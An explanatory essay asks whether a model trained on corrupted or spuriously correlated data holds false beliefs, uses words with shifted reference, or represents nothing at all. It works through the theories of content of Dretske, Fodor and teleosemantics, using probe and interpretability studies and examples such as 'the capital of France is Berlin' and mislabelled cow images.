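# How corrupted training data and spurious correlations affect what AI systems believe and refer to

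## Two ways bad data could change a trained system

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written out by a programmer. The examples are often bad, because web pages contain mistakes and lies, tired people mislabel photographs, and even a collection of true sentences can contain accidental patterns. Engineers mostly treat this as a problem of accuracy, since a system trained on worse data gives more wrong answers. Philosophers of mind and language also ask why an answer looks wrong, since there can be more than one reason. A person who says "the capital of France is Berlin" may have a false belief about France, or may use the word "France" for Germany, in which case the belief is true and only the word is odd. Bad data could in principle give a trained system false beliefs or change what its internal states and words are about.

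### How a network learns

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a connection strength called a weight, combines the results and passes them on. During training, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, has 175 billion of these adjustable numbers, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026).

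An image classifier learns from pictures that carry labels such as "cat", usually supplied by people. A language model needs no labels, because the text provides the answers: given the words so far, the right answer is whatever word came next. (Strictly, the unit is the token, a word or a piece of one.) The model gives a probability to every possible next token. A loss function then turns the error into a number, which grows, as *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) describes it, with the distance between the model's probabilities and a distribution that puts everything on the true successor. In the usual form, the loss on a single token is

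−log P(next token | tokens so far).

Suppose a document contains "The capital of France is Berlin", and the model gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.01 at that point. Its loss, using natural logarithms, is about 4.6. If it had given "Berlin" a probability of 0.9, the loss would have been about 0.1. The algorithm calculates a small change to each weight that would lower the loss, makes those changes, and moves on to more text. Developers call this stage pre-training. In post-training, they refine the model with chosen examples or rewards for good outputs.

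The loss depends on how well the model predicts the text, not on whether the text is true. Suppose "Berlin" follows the words "The capital of France is" in a fraction q of their appearances and "Paris" follows in the rest. If the model gives "Berlin" probability p and "Paris" the remainder, its average loss there is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p = q. If "Berlin" appeared once in a thousand times, the model would therefore minimize its loss by giving it a probability of 0.001. Real networks are more complicated because they use the same weights in every context, so other sentences about France also affect the answer.

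### Activations and probes

When a trained network processes an input, each unit produces a number called its activation. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations change with each input, so researchers look at the activations to learn how the network processes a particular sentence.

The most common tool for this is the probe, which Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers*. A researcher runs the trained model on many inputs, records the activations at some layer, and trains a second, usually much simpler classifier to predict a property of the input from those activations alone. For the France example, a researcher could feed in sentences about capitals, half of them true, and train a probe to distinguish the true ones from the false ones.

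A probe's success is only limited evidence about the model. The probe may have memorised its own training set, so Hewitt and Liang, whose work Belinkov reviews, also train the probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract that score from its score on the real labels. A bigger difficulty is that the activations can contain information the model never uses. Ravichander and colleagues, also in Belinkov's review, trained models on data in which a linguistic property was useless for the task and found that probes could still recover it.

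To find out whether a model uses an internal state, researchers change that state and see whether the output changes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives a simple example in which researchers could take the activations that seem to mark the word "these" as plural, change them by hand to singular, and check whether "apple" becomes a likelier next word than "apples". If it does, the model was relying on those activations.

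### Three kinds of bad data

Falsehoods in a corpus, the text a developer trains a model on, can be random or coherent. Random errors differ unpredictably from case to case, while coherent errors come from one rule applied consistently. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, made both kinds from the same 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. The random version replaces each name with a random name of the same type, so "France" could become "Peru" in one sentence and "Norway" in the next. The coherent version replaces each name the same way everywhere, so every "France" becomes "Japan" and every "Paris" becomes "Tokyo". Both versions keep the grammar intact, but random replacement breaks up the patterns of which names occur together.

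The difference matters for meaning. A reader who works out Krestnikov's coherent rule can reverse it and recover the original article, at least if no two names were merged into one, but nobody can recover the original from the random version. One might therefore think that the coherent text, unlike the random one, is a correct encyclopedia in a slightly different language.

Training data can contain spurious correlations even if every sentence in it is true. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night. The two vary together because both depend on the phase of the moon, but altering the tide would not change the light. Statisticians call such a correlation spurious because it is not causal. That test is a little strict for machine learning, where a classifier can identify cats well by relying on whiskers,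 even though whiskers do not cause anything to be a cat. Here the term covers any regularity in the training data that does not hold, or does not matter, where the system is meant to work.

The standard example of a spurious correlation is a story, which *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) tells as legend, about a model the US military wanted for recognising tanks. In the story, every photograph was labelled correctly, but those with tanks were taken in different weather from those without, so the model learned to respond to features such as the amount of blue in the sky. The same can happen with text. If most of a corpus's reports about France covered summit meetings in the German capital, they would associate "France" and "capital" with "Berlin" even if every sentence were true.

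Cleaning the data would not remove all false outputs, so a false output is not by itself a sign of bad data. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) points out that a model trained only on the true sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may well give a reasonable probability to "Leila owns a cat".

### Representation, content, reference and belief

A representation is an internal state that carries content and guides what the system does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) distinguish the vehicle, which is the physical or computational item (such as a pattern of activations), from the content, which is what the item is about. Machine learning researchers often use "representation" more loosely, for any activations in the middle of a network, whether or not those have a definite content. This section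 uses the stricter sense.

The content of a representation is what it means or is about, and it determines when the representation is correct. A state with the content that Berlin is the capital of France is correct if and only if Berlin is the capital of France. Reference is the narrower relation between a word or internal symbol and the thing or kind it stands for, as "France" stands for the country.

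A belief is a state in which a system takes something to be true and uses it in reasoning and action. Quite different states can have the same content. Williams and colleagues, for example, contrast believing that the house is on fire with intending to set it on fire. Philosophers disagree about how much a state must do to count as a belief, but on most accounts a state in the activations that affects nothing else is a poor candidate.

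### Four readings of the Berlin sentence

Suppose a developer trains a language model on a corpus in which "The capital of France is Berlin" is common and the correct sentence almost never appears. When a user asks for the capital of France, the model answers "Berlin". What has gone wrong?

The natural answer is that the model has a false belief about France. Its word "France" refers to the same country as everyone else's, and an internal state with false content guides its replies. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give an argument that supports the claim about reference. They imagine a student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, the false claim that he proved arithmetic incomplete. (Gödel proved this.) When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, so his word refers to Peano even though his only information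 fits Gödel. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would have said nothing. Luke differs from the ants, on Mandelkern and Linzen's account, because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. The names in a model's training text have the same kind of history, which may be enough for the model's words to refer too. The argument concerns only words, so it leaves open whether the model believes anything.

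Alternatively, the model's words may have changed their reference. "France" might now refer to Germany, or "capital" might refer to some other relation between cities and countries, such as being the foreign city that a country's leaders visit most. The sentence could then be true. This looks far-fetched for a single stray sentence, but much less so when a consistent rule has altered the whole corpus.

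Alternatively, the model might correctly represent its texts. It would have learned that "Berlin" follows these words, which is true of the texts. Krestnikov writes, "Models compress text, not reality." *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that has high likelihood on the training text. A model that has learned its task well can give such an answer. Still, a loss that rewards predicting text does not settle what the model's states are about, since keeping track of cities might be a good way to predict sentences about them.

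Finally, perhaps the model represents nothing. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) traces one version of this view to Bender and Koller, who define meaning as a relation between linguistic form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. On that definition, a model that receives only form would have no access to meaning. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) gives a milder version, in which a model's words can have meaning derivatively, through a causal chain back to the texts people wrote, as the words in a photocopied letter do. On this version, the output is a false sentence about France even if nothing inside the model represents France.

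Some of these readings can be true together. For example, the output word could refer to France while the internal state that produced it is only about patterns of text.

### Correction or translation

What anyone should do about the answer depends on whether the model has a false belief or its word has shifted in reference. To correct a false belief, the developer would add true sentences to the training data or edit the faulty state, and then look for other answers that depended on it. If the reference has shifted, so that "France" in the model's usage means Germany, a user should translate it as "Germany", and a developer who trains the model on "The capital of France is Paris" would at first be teaching it something false.

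People make this choice all the time. Jonathan Bennett, reviewing the philosopher Donald Davidson, describes hearing a speaker say "connive", which means to turn a blind eye to wrongdoing, and taking him to mean "conspire". The hearer concludes that the speaker has made a mistake about the word. It would be perverse to argue with him about whether anyone had turned a blind eye.

If the model is reporting what is in its training texts, neither remedy quite fits, and the developer has to get it to report which city is the capital regardless of those texts. If it represents nothing, the developer can change how often it outputs "Berlin", but there is no opinion to correct. The difference also affects attempts to catch models lying. Williams and colleagues describe research that tries to read a model's "beliefs" from its activations and compare them with its outputs. If the model's words had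 shifted in meaning, a detector that assumed their ordinary meanings could count a true statement as a lie.

Evidence on this question comes from training history, internal structure and use. Training history covers where the words came from and what the loss rewarded. It matters a great deal to externalists, who hold that reference depends on causal and social history as well as on what the speaker believes. Probes and interventions provide the evidence about internal structure. Use is what the model then does with its answer.

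The Berlin sentence alone is very little evidence of what the model believes or what it means by "France". According to the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on conceptual schemes, Davidson held that ascribing a single belief makes sense only against a background of others. Interpreting the sentence therefore requires the model's answers to other questions. If the model writes "Berlin" after that exact string and "Paris" after every paraphrase, there is little reason to speak of a belief. If it places France next to Spain but directs someone looking for the French parliament to Berlin, a false belief looks likely. If it describes France as bordering Poland and having the Bundestag as its parliament, "France" has probably come to mean Germany.

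Conversation is less useful for distinguishing a belief about France from a correct grasp of the texts, since both would produce many of the same replies. Researchers can do better by choosing sentences whose truth doesn't match how likely they are to appear in training text. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how models' activations differ between true and false statements, used data that distinguish true statements from likely ones.

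### States that can be wrong

Suppose a probe finds a state that reliably occurs with the sentences about France and Berlin. That establishes a statistical dependence, which cannot be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates this with smoke. If smoke means fire in the way that spots mean measles, then wherever there is smoke, there is fire. By contrast, the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" keeps its meaning even when Colleen is well.

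Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, show that a purely statistical notion of representation can miss errors. Someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the visual image will reach to the left for an object on the right. We would naturally say that the person's visual system misrepresents where things are, but its internal states carry as much information about the scene as before, so a measure of information would not detect the error. Similarly, people often see a face in an electrical outlet. If a brain area responds alike to faces and outlets, then judged by its correlations it represents "face or outlet" and is always right. Philosophers call this difficulty the disjunction problem. The response to the outlet counts as a mistake only relative to a task, such as identifying other people. Baker and colleagues also allow for a notion of error based on actual use,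 which involves finding the state that caused the mistaken action.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), drawing on work by Harding, turns this into three tests. First, a probe must be able to read the property from the model's activations. Second, removing that information must make the model worse at its task. Third, when the probe reads the wrong value, shifting the activations towards the right one must improve the model's performance, which suggests that the original state was a misrepresentation and that it hurt performance. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third test as a requirement for representation, because a mostly inaccurate representation can still support robust success within a particular task.

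That objection seems fair, since a state may represent something without ever failing this test. But anyone who says that the Berlin model has a false belief needs some fact that makes France, rather than the training text, the thing the state has to match. It isn't enough that the state varies with that text.

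## When correlation fixes content, can a trained system be wrong?

Perhaps a state is about France, or about cows, because of what it occurred with while the system was learning. If a state in an image classifier became active whenever a picture showed a cow and at no other time, it is natural to say that the state means "cow". Applied to bad data, this idea supports an argument that the system makes no mistakes:

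1. A state's content is whatever the state correlated with during learning.
2. Corrupted data change what the state correlates with during learning.
3. So corrupted data change the state's content.
4. A state is in error only when its content does not fit the case to which the system applies it.
5. So a system that responds after training just as it did during training is not in error. It is right about something else.

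Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, and step 4 is close to a definition, so the argument depends mostly on steps 1 and 2. If the argument succeeds, a classifier trained on mislabelled photographs doesn't misrepresent anything, and we need to translate its outputs rather than correct them.

### Dretske's condition

The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the best-known version of premise 1. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, starts with information and builds content out of it. A signal carries the information that some thing s has a property F when

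Pr(s is F | signal, k) = 1, while Pr(s is F | k) < 1,

where k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge, for example, carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if the reading makes the probability of petrol 1.

Dretske gives three reasons not to lower the required probability to 0.9. First, a signal could make F 0.91 probable and G 0.91 probable while making the two together less than 0.9 probable. It would then carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G, but not the information that s is both. Second, information would be lost in copying. If C makes B 0.91 probable and B makes A 0.91 probable, C may make A less than 0.9 probable, even though each link meets the threshold. Third, Dretske wants information to be what one needs in order to know, and someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls doesn't know that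 it is red.

Other philosophers found this too strict, including Suppes in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book. Dretske defends it by arguing that every measurement treats some conditions as fixed. Nobody calls a voltmeter's reading noisy just because its spring might suddenly go soft. He calls these fixed conditions "channel conditions" and gives their failure a probability of 0.

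Information in this sense cannot be false, so Dretske needs a further step to explain how a belief can be. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, giving feedback, until some structure in the child's head responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. Later the child sees an aeroplane and says "bird". The structure is now active without the information it developed to carry, and the child has a false belief. On this account, the learning period alone fixes the structure's content, so later responses to things that are not birds count as errors.

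This allows for mistakes after training, but corrupted data introduce mistakes during training. Jerry Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, quotes a passage from Dretske's book about the care teachers take during learning to make sure that the signals deliver the information. No one checks a training set of a few billion web pages that carefully.

### Fifty horses among the cows

Suppose that 1,000 images in a training set are labeled "cow" but 50 of them show horses, and that the trained network has a state that is active for exactly these 1,000 images. The probability of a cow given the state is 0.95, so "cow" fails Dretske's condition, but "cow or horse" meets it. Dretske identifies content with the most specific information a state carries, so the content may be narrower still. If the 50 horses were the only horses photographed at dusk, it might be "cow or horse at dusk". A deployed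 classifier that outputs "cow" for a horse at dusk would then be correct.

Lowering the bar does not help much. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, ask why it should be set at 0.95 rather than 0.949. In this example, "cow" just passes a bar of 0.95, so replacing one cow photograph with a horse photograph would change the meaning of the state. "Cow or horse" also still passes when the bar is low enough for "cow" to pass.

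Dretske might treat a tired labeller as he treats a soft spring, as a breach of channel conditions. But he sets a demanding standard for ignoring a possibility. In his example, someone who watches Jimmy walk in does not thereby know that Jimmy is back if Jimmy's twin, Johnny, might have walked in instead, even if Johnny is seldom back at that hour. By that standard, it is hard to ignore the mislabelled horses, which actually turned up fifty times.

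Premise 2 can fail, however, because the errors change what the label correlates with, but not necessarily what the state correlates with. If the training set also contains many correctly labelled horses, the network may in effect treat the 50 mislabelled horses as noise and learn a state that is active for the 950 cows and for none of the horses. The probability of a cow given that state is 1, so "cow" passes despite the bad labels. The argument therefore applies only to errors that the network has fitted.

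### Cows on grass

Now suppose that every label is right, but all 1,000 cows stand on grass and no other image contains grass. A state that is active for exactly these images makes both "cow" and "grass" certain, at least if probabilities are frequencies in the training set. Unlike in the example with the mislabelled horses, the intended content, "cow", remains a candidate, but "grass" fits equally well.

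Dretske can reply that content depends on which properties of the signal cause the response, not on mere frequencies. If all the spheres in some region happen to be plastic, he says, a state can carry the information that a thing is a sphere without carrying the information that it is plastic, because the state depends on shape, not material. He even separates properties that go together by law. Every sample of water a child sees contains oxygen, yet the child learns the concept of water, not of oxygen, and a teacher can show this by presenting rust or air and seeing that the child does not respond.

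The same test works on a classifier. A researcher can show it a cow on a beach and then an empty meadow. If the state is active for the beach and not for the meadow, it means "cow"; if the other way round, it means "grass". That breaks the tie, but it doesn't produce an error. A network that relies on grass has a state that means "grass", and when the state becomes active for an empty meadow it is accurate. (The connection between cows and grass is also not sheer accident, since cows eat it. Dretske's examples are of pure coincidence or strict law, and most regularities in a collection of photographs lie somewhere between.)

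The condition has a more drastic effect on systems trained on text. Dretske, in *Epistemology and Information*, points out that a computer will store and retrieve "Paris is the capital of Italy" in exactly the same way as "Paris is the capital of France", but that this does not turn the false sentence into information. Nothing can carry the information that Paris is the capital of Italy, because it isn't. So no state of a language model can have developed to carry that information, however often the sentence appears in the corpus. The sentence can carry information about the corpus, such as which words tend to follow which. The model could still have a false belief if it assembled the content from parts ("Paris", "capital", "Italy") that each got their meaning from true sentences, but then the correlations of the whole sentence would not fix the belief's content.

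### Where training ends

Fodor called Dretske's appeal to the learning period "ingenious but hopeless". Among other things, he objected that no moment divides learning a symbol from using it in earnest. He also objected that the proposal covers only learned symbols, so innate information could never be false.

Neither complaint matters much for a neural network. Developers stop changing the weights at a known step, and nearly everything the network can do comes from training. Developers often train a released model further, which makes the end of training a little less sharp, but each version still has a definite last update.

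Fodor's main objection concerns what would have happened if the learner had met other things during training. Suppose a learner sees only cows during training and responds correctly every time. After training, it sees a horse at dusk and produces the "cow" response. Dretske wants to call this an error. But the learner would presumably have responded the same way if it had seen that horse during training. If we include such possible cases, the response was correlated with "cow or horse at dusk" all along. Dretske seems committed to including them because, as Fodor notes, he holds that someone who learns the word "water" from only one of two similar liquids on a planet has a concept that covers both, if the other would have produced the same response.

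This objection is stronger for a trained network because its training ends at a definite point. The weights stay fixed after the last update, so if the deployed network misclassifies a photograph, it would also have misclassified it at the end of training. Fodor had to assume this about his learner, but a developer can confirm it by running the photograph through a copy of the network saved at that point.

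Fodor rejects the answer that a response is wrong if the teacher would have corrected it, because content would then depend on what the teacher intended. Intentions already have content, and the theory was meant to explain content without assuming any. His objection also applies to supervised training, even though the "teacher" there is a file of labels and a loss function, neither of which intends anything. If we say that a state means whatever the labels would have rewarded, we get the right result for a horse labelled "horse", but not for the 50 mislabelled horses, where the labels rewarded the wrong response. To count those responses as errors, we have to appeal to what the labellers meant to do.

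### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, which he published in 1987 and refined in 1990, ranks the causes of a state instead of measuring how well each correlates with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three conditions. A state means "cow" if

- it is a law that cows cause the state;
- anything else that causes it does so only because cows do, and not the other way round;
- this dependence holds at a single time, and is not just a matter of which connection came first.

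The last condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did earlier, but salivation does not mean "food".

*Covariance II*, a critical book chapter on the theory, explains the idea with mice and shrews. Shrews trigger someone's "mouse" state because they look like mice. If the person learned to tell the two apart, mice would still trigger the state but shrews would not. But if mice did not trigger it, shrews would not either. So the state means "mouse", and the person makes a mistake when a shrew triggers it.

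Whether the theory counts the 50 horses as errors depends on how the network came to respond to them. Suppose it responds because, at dusk, they have the same outline as cows. Further training could remove the response to horses and leave the response to cows, whereas removing the response to that outline would end both. The state then means "cow" and the responses to horses are errors, even though the horses were labelled "cow" in the training data, which contradicts the conclusion of the opening argument. Suppose instead that the network has memorised each of the 50 photographs from details such as a fence post or a watermark. It would still respond to those photographs if cows no longer had any effect on it, so its response to the horses does not depend on its response to cows, and the theory gives no reason to say that the state means "cow".

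What the state means in the grass case also depends on what triggers it. If grass alone triggers the state, cows trigger it only by standing on grass, so it means "grass" and its response to an empty meadow is not an error. If the state needs a cow and grass together, neither connection is more basic than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar difficulty with jadeite and nephrite, two minerals that people once could not tell apart and took to be one stone, jade. Anything that stopped one mineral from triggering the thought of jade would have stopped the other too, so on Fodor's conditions the thought could not mean either mineral.

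The chapter on mice and shrews raises a deeper problem. The asymmetry depends on how we imagine breaking each connection. To break the shrew connection, we imagine that shrews no longer look like mice, and mice still trigger the state. To break the mouse connection, we imagine that the mouse-like look no longer has any effect, so shrews stop triggering the state too. If we instead imagined that mice no longer looked like mice, shrews would go on triggering it. For a classifier, changing how the animals look means editing the photographs, while removing the effect of the look means editing the weights. Fodor's theory needs a reason to use one method for shrews and the other for mice, and it is hard to see what that reason would be.

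The same chapter describes a girl, Broomhilda, whose tribe needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that her teachers train her entirely on shrews. When she sees a shrew and takes it for what the potion needs, she seems to be wrong, because her thought is about mice. Yet the thought's connection to mice is no more basic than its connection to shrews, since she learned about shrews only because the tribe needed mice, and she responds to mice only because she practiced on shrews. She resembles a classifier whose "cow" images all show horses, but differs in a big way because she knows that mice work in the potion and shrews don't. An image classifier usually has no such knowledge to tie its state to the missing animal, though a language model might.

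A last objection, noted by the encyclopedia, is that a well-placed electrode could trigger a brain state whether or not dogs, for example, ever did, which violates Fodor's second condition. This problem is almost theoretical for brains, but researchers routinely set a neural network's activations by hand. Unless Fodor can exclude such causes, no state in any network means anything on his theory.

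### Causes near and far

So far, the alternatives to "cow" have been other things in the scene. But the state could also mean something on the causal path from the cow to the state, such as the light that reaches the camera or the pattern of pixels that reaches the network. Philosophers call the problem of explaining why it means "cow" and not "pixel pattern of such a kind" the distality problem. It is acute for language models because they are connected to a place like France only through the text people have written about it.

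Roche and Sober checked whether probabilities could solve the disjunction problem and the distality problem together. They took eight simple theories on which content depends only on the probabilities connecting a state with its possible causes. Two of the eight are equivalent, which leaves seven:

| A state means X when... | Solves disjunction? | Solves distality? |
|---|---|---|
| X is certain, given the state | No | No |
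| the state is certain, given X | Yes | No |
| the state makes X more probable | Yes | No |
| X is more probable than any rival, given the state | No | Yes |
| the state is more probable given X than given any rival | Yes | No |
| the state raises the probability of X more than that of any rival | Yes | No |
| X raises the probability of the state more than any rival does | Yes | No |

They then combined the eight in every possible way with "and" and with "or", which gave 240 hybrids. None of these solves both problems either.

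The reasons are fairly simple. Where content is whatever the state makes most probable, disjunctions win, since "cow or horse" can never be less probable than "cow". Where it depends on how strongly the cause affects the state, the nearest cause wins. Write B for the state, X for the cow and C for the pixel pattern, and suppose that the cow makes no further difference once the pixels are settled. Then

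Pr(B | X) − Pr(B) = [(Pr(C | X) − Pr(C)) / (1 − Pr(C))] × [Pr(B | C) − Pr(B)].

Unless cows always produce that pattern, the first factor on the right is less than 1, so the cow raises the probability of the state by less than the pixels do. In an image classifier, the assumption about pixels is exactly true because the network receives only pixels.

A "yes" in the table means only that the theory gives the right answer for at least one possible set of probabilities. For example, suppose that a state means whatever it raises the probability of the most, and that the training set has 10,000 images, including another 1,000 horses with correct labels. The state raises the probability of a cow from 0.095 to 0.95, a gain of 0.855, and that of a cow or horse from 0.2 to 1, a gain of 0.8. The theory therefore favors "cow" over "cow or horse", which makes the 50 horses errors. But the probability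 of "cow or horse at dusk" rises from 0.1 to 1, a gain of 0.9, so the theory favors this narrower disjunction over "cow", and it counts the 50 horses as correct.

Sober, Shapiro and Roche, in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, argue that error is possible if content requires only a positive correlation. They are right, since the state here correlates with cows and is still wrong 50 times. But it also correlates with grazing animals, both disjunctions and many pixel patterns, so we need a further reason to say its content is "cow".

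Roche and Sober found one theory that solves both problems as they define them. It compares the squares of the probabilities before and after, but they see no good reason for squaring them. The theory also fails a slightly harder version of the disjunction problem, in which both causes make the state more probable. They conclude that the research should continue. For corrupted data, their result means that a theory that can count the mislabelled horse as an error tends to imply that the system represents the pixels.

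### Errors that correlations hide

This difficulty also affects interpretability, the research that tries to work out what a network's internal states do. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a published dialogue, Wentworth and Petersen consider a network with a state that means "horse" but sometimes becomes active for a cow at night. A researcher looking for a state that is active if and only if there is a horse will either pass over this one or conclude that it has several unrelated meanings, when it has one and the network is sometimes wrong. Wentworth and Petersen argue that correlations alone cannot distinguish a state with several meanings from a state with one meaning that is sometimes active by mistake. They suggest looking at the state's function, meaning what training optimised it to do.

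Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make the same point about research that compares whole networks. They argue that similar arrangements of internal states don't settle what any state is about. They are responding to researchers who found that large models arrange their internal states in increasingly similar ways and inferred that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues, who showed that larger models offer more chances for accidental correlation between activations and whatever a researcher is looking for. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, much of the reported similarity disappeared.

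Commenters on the dialogue proposed a different remedy. One argues that what an observer expects next shows whether they mistook a cow for a horse. An observer who confidently expects a torch to reveal a horse, and then sees a cow, was wrong, but one who gives even odds to brown fur and black-and-white patches may really have had the concept "horse or cow at night". Another commenter distinguishes misrepresentation from mismeasurement. The state a researcher has picked out may respond to raccoons while the network's real cat detector does not, or later parts of the network may correct the mistake.

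The appeal to predictions seems to be the best reply for someone who wants to explain content by correlations alone, because it considers what a state leads to as well as what triggers it. It helps little with a classifier that only outputs a label, since such a network makes no further predictions. A language model makes predictions constantly, but they are about the next token, and the Berlin model's predictions about its corpus come true. One of the commenters tentatively suggests that even his own beliefs are only ever about his future observations. If that were right, the distality problem would have no solution, and a model trained on false sentences about France could be wrong only about sentences.

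## Content fixed by what training selected for

Wentworth and Petersen suggested asking what training optimised a state to do, not just what it correlates with. Philosophers have developed the same idea for animals since the 1980s under the name teleosemantics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, on these theories, the content of a mental state depends at least in part on functions.

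A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. On the usual account, a trait's function is the effect of its past instances that explains why the trait still exists. Past hearts kept animals alive by pumping, and the noise made no difference to survival. The account also covers learning, so a state can acquire a function within an animal's lifetime if the animal keeps that state because of an effect it had.

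A heart in cardiac arrest still has the function of pumping. *In Defense of Proper Functions*, by Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of teleosemantics, argues that a device can have a function it cannot perform. This makes error possible. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the example of neurons in the visual cortex whose function is to detect edges. If one fires when there is no edge, it malfunctions and so misrepresents the scene. This account does not need Dretske's condition that the neuron's firing make an edge certain.

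The state does not have to be right most of the time. Suppose an alarm state makes a rabbit run, and it is triggered by a hawk one time in twenty and by a harmless shadow the rest of the time. A rabbit that runs from a shadow loses a few seconds of grazing, while one that fails to run from a hawk dies. The state correlates better with shadows than with hawks, but rabbits still have it because it helps them escape hawks. It therefore means "hawk", even though it is wrong 95% of the time.

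### The frog and the pellet

Teleosemantic theories differ on whether a state's content depends on what causes it or on how the system uses it. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics* (2016), illustrates the second option with monkeys' alarm calls, using Millikan's distinction between a signal's producer and its consumer. On this view, the call's content is the circumstance in which the response of its consumers, the monkeys that hear it, would help them survive. If they respond by climbing a tree, which is a good way to escape a leopard, the call means "leopard" regardless of what caused the monkey to make it.

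Karen Neander instead looked to a state's causes, holding that a state represents the feature it has the function of responding to. Nicholas Shea's theory combines the two approaches. A state must carry information about something, or match its structure, and the system must use that information or match to succeed at a task. The system's history determines which outcomes count as success.

The standard test case is a frog. Certain cells in its visual system fire at anything small, dark and moving, and the frog snaps at it. In a pond, such things are mostly flies, but a frog will also snap at an air-gun pellet. If content depends on use, the cells' firing means "food", because snapping only helps when there is food, so the frog is wrong about the pellet. If content depends on causes, the firing means "small, dark, moving thing", and the frog is right about the pellet but unlucky that it isn't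 food.

The frog's evolutionary history does not settle what these cells represent. Whenever one of its ancestors got fed by snapping at something, the target was small, dark and moving, and it was also a fly and food. The target's appearance explains why the cells fired, and the fact that it was food explains why firing helped, so the full explanation of why frogs have these cells includes both. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* credits Fodor with raising this objection in 1990 and lists more than a dozen attempts to answer it. *How Frogs See the World* proposes choosing the content that fits the best scientific explanation of the frog's behaviour, instead of relying on intuition.

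Coelho Mollo and Millière think such worries are misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. That may be fair for frogs, since a biologist can predict when a frog will snap without deciding what the frog is representing. It is less satisfying for a system trained on bad data, because whether its output is an error depends on what the system is representing.

### What gradient descent selects for

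Neural networks do not breed. Training changes each weight w by a small step,

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) nevertheless counts this as a form of selection. It considers the objection that the changes are not random, since the gradient biases them towards improvement, and replies that allowing biased search does little harm. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) finds the random variation in the starting weights, from which training strengthens the patterns that reduce error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* applies the idea to content by tying a weight's function to its role in lowering the loss. This seems good enough for teleosemantics, which only needs the past effects of a state to explain why the state is there.

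A more serious difference between frogs and networks is that training can reinforce a network's mistakes. A frog that swallows a pellet goes hungry regardless of what anyone believes about the pellet, but a network that answers "cow" for a horse labelled "cow" gets the same reduction in loss as it would for a real cow. The loss compares the output with the label, so the actual animal affects the weights only through the pixels and the label.

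What, then, does training select for? It could be the true answer, the label or word that the data supplied, or the likely next word. Suppose "The capital of France is" appears 1,000 times in a corpus, followed by "Berlin" 999 times and by "Paris" once. The three options give different verdicts on a model's answers:

| Training selected for | "Berlin" where the text has "Berlin" | "Berlin" where the text has "Paris" | "Paris" where the text has "Berlin" |
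|---|---|---|---|
| the true answer | wrong | wrong | right |
| the word supplied | right | wrong | wrong |
| the likely next word | right | right | wrong |

The first two options also apply to image classifiers. If training selected for the true answer, a network that classifies the 50 mislabelled horses as cows is wrong about all 50. If training selected for the supplied label, that network is right about all 50, and a network that answered "horse" despite the bad labels would be wrong.

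Taken alone, the Berlin sentence fits the first option badly. The weights that produce "Berlin" survived training because "Berlin" came next, regardless of France's actual capital. But Millikan also allows for derived functions, which a device gets from the mechanism that produced it. A chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever the animal sits on. If the chameleon sits on a tablecloth of a colour no chameleon has met before, the colour its skin takes on is still supposed to match the tablecloth. Millikan adds that a mechanism working in abnormal conditions may produce something that cannot perform its function.

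Suppose a language model has a single mechanism for recalling capitals, and its training corpus is right about 99 countries but says that the capital of France is Berlin. If the mechanism lowered the loss by matching countries to their capitals, then its state for France is supposed to match France's capital too, and "Berlin" is an error. If the corpus were wrong about all 100 countries, training would not have selected the mechanism for matching countries to their capitals. The false sentence about France would therefore count as a source of error partly because the corpus is right about the other countries.

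The same mechanism can also be described differently. Perhaps it lowered the loss by matching countries to whatever the texts call their capitals. This description explains its success in all 100 cases, while the first explains only 99.

### The case for functions directed at the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some language models have states that are about the world. The final version of their paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for such a state. It must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

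They think the first condition is easy to meet. People who live in the world write the text, so the text carries information about the world, and so does a model trained on it. The model's link to the world is indirect, but so are many human ones. Most people can think about enriched uranium even though they have never been near it.

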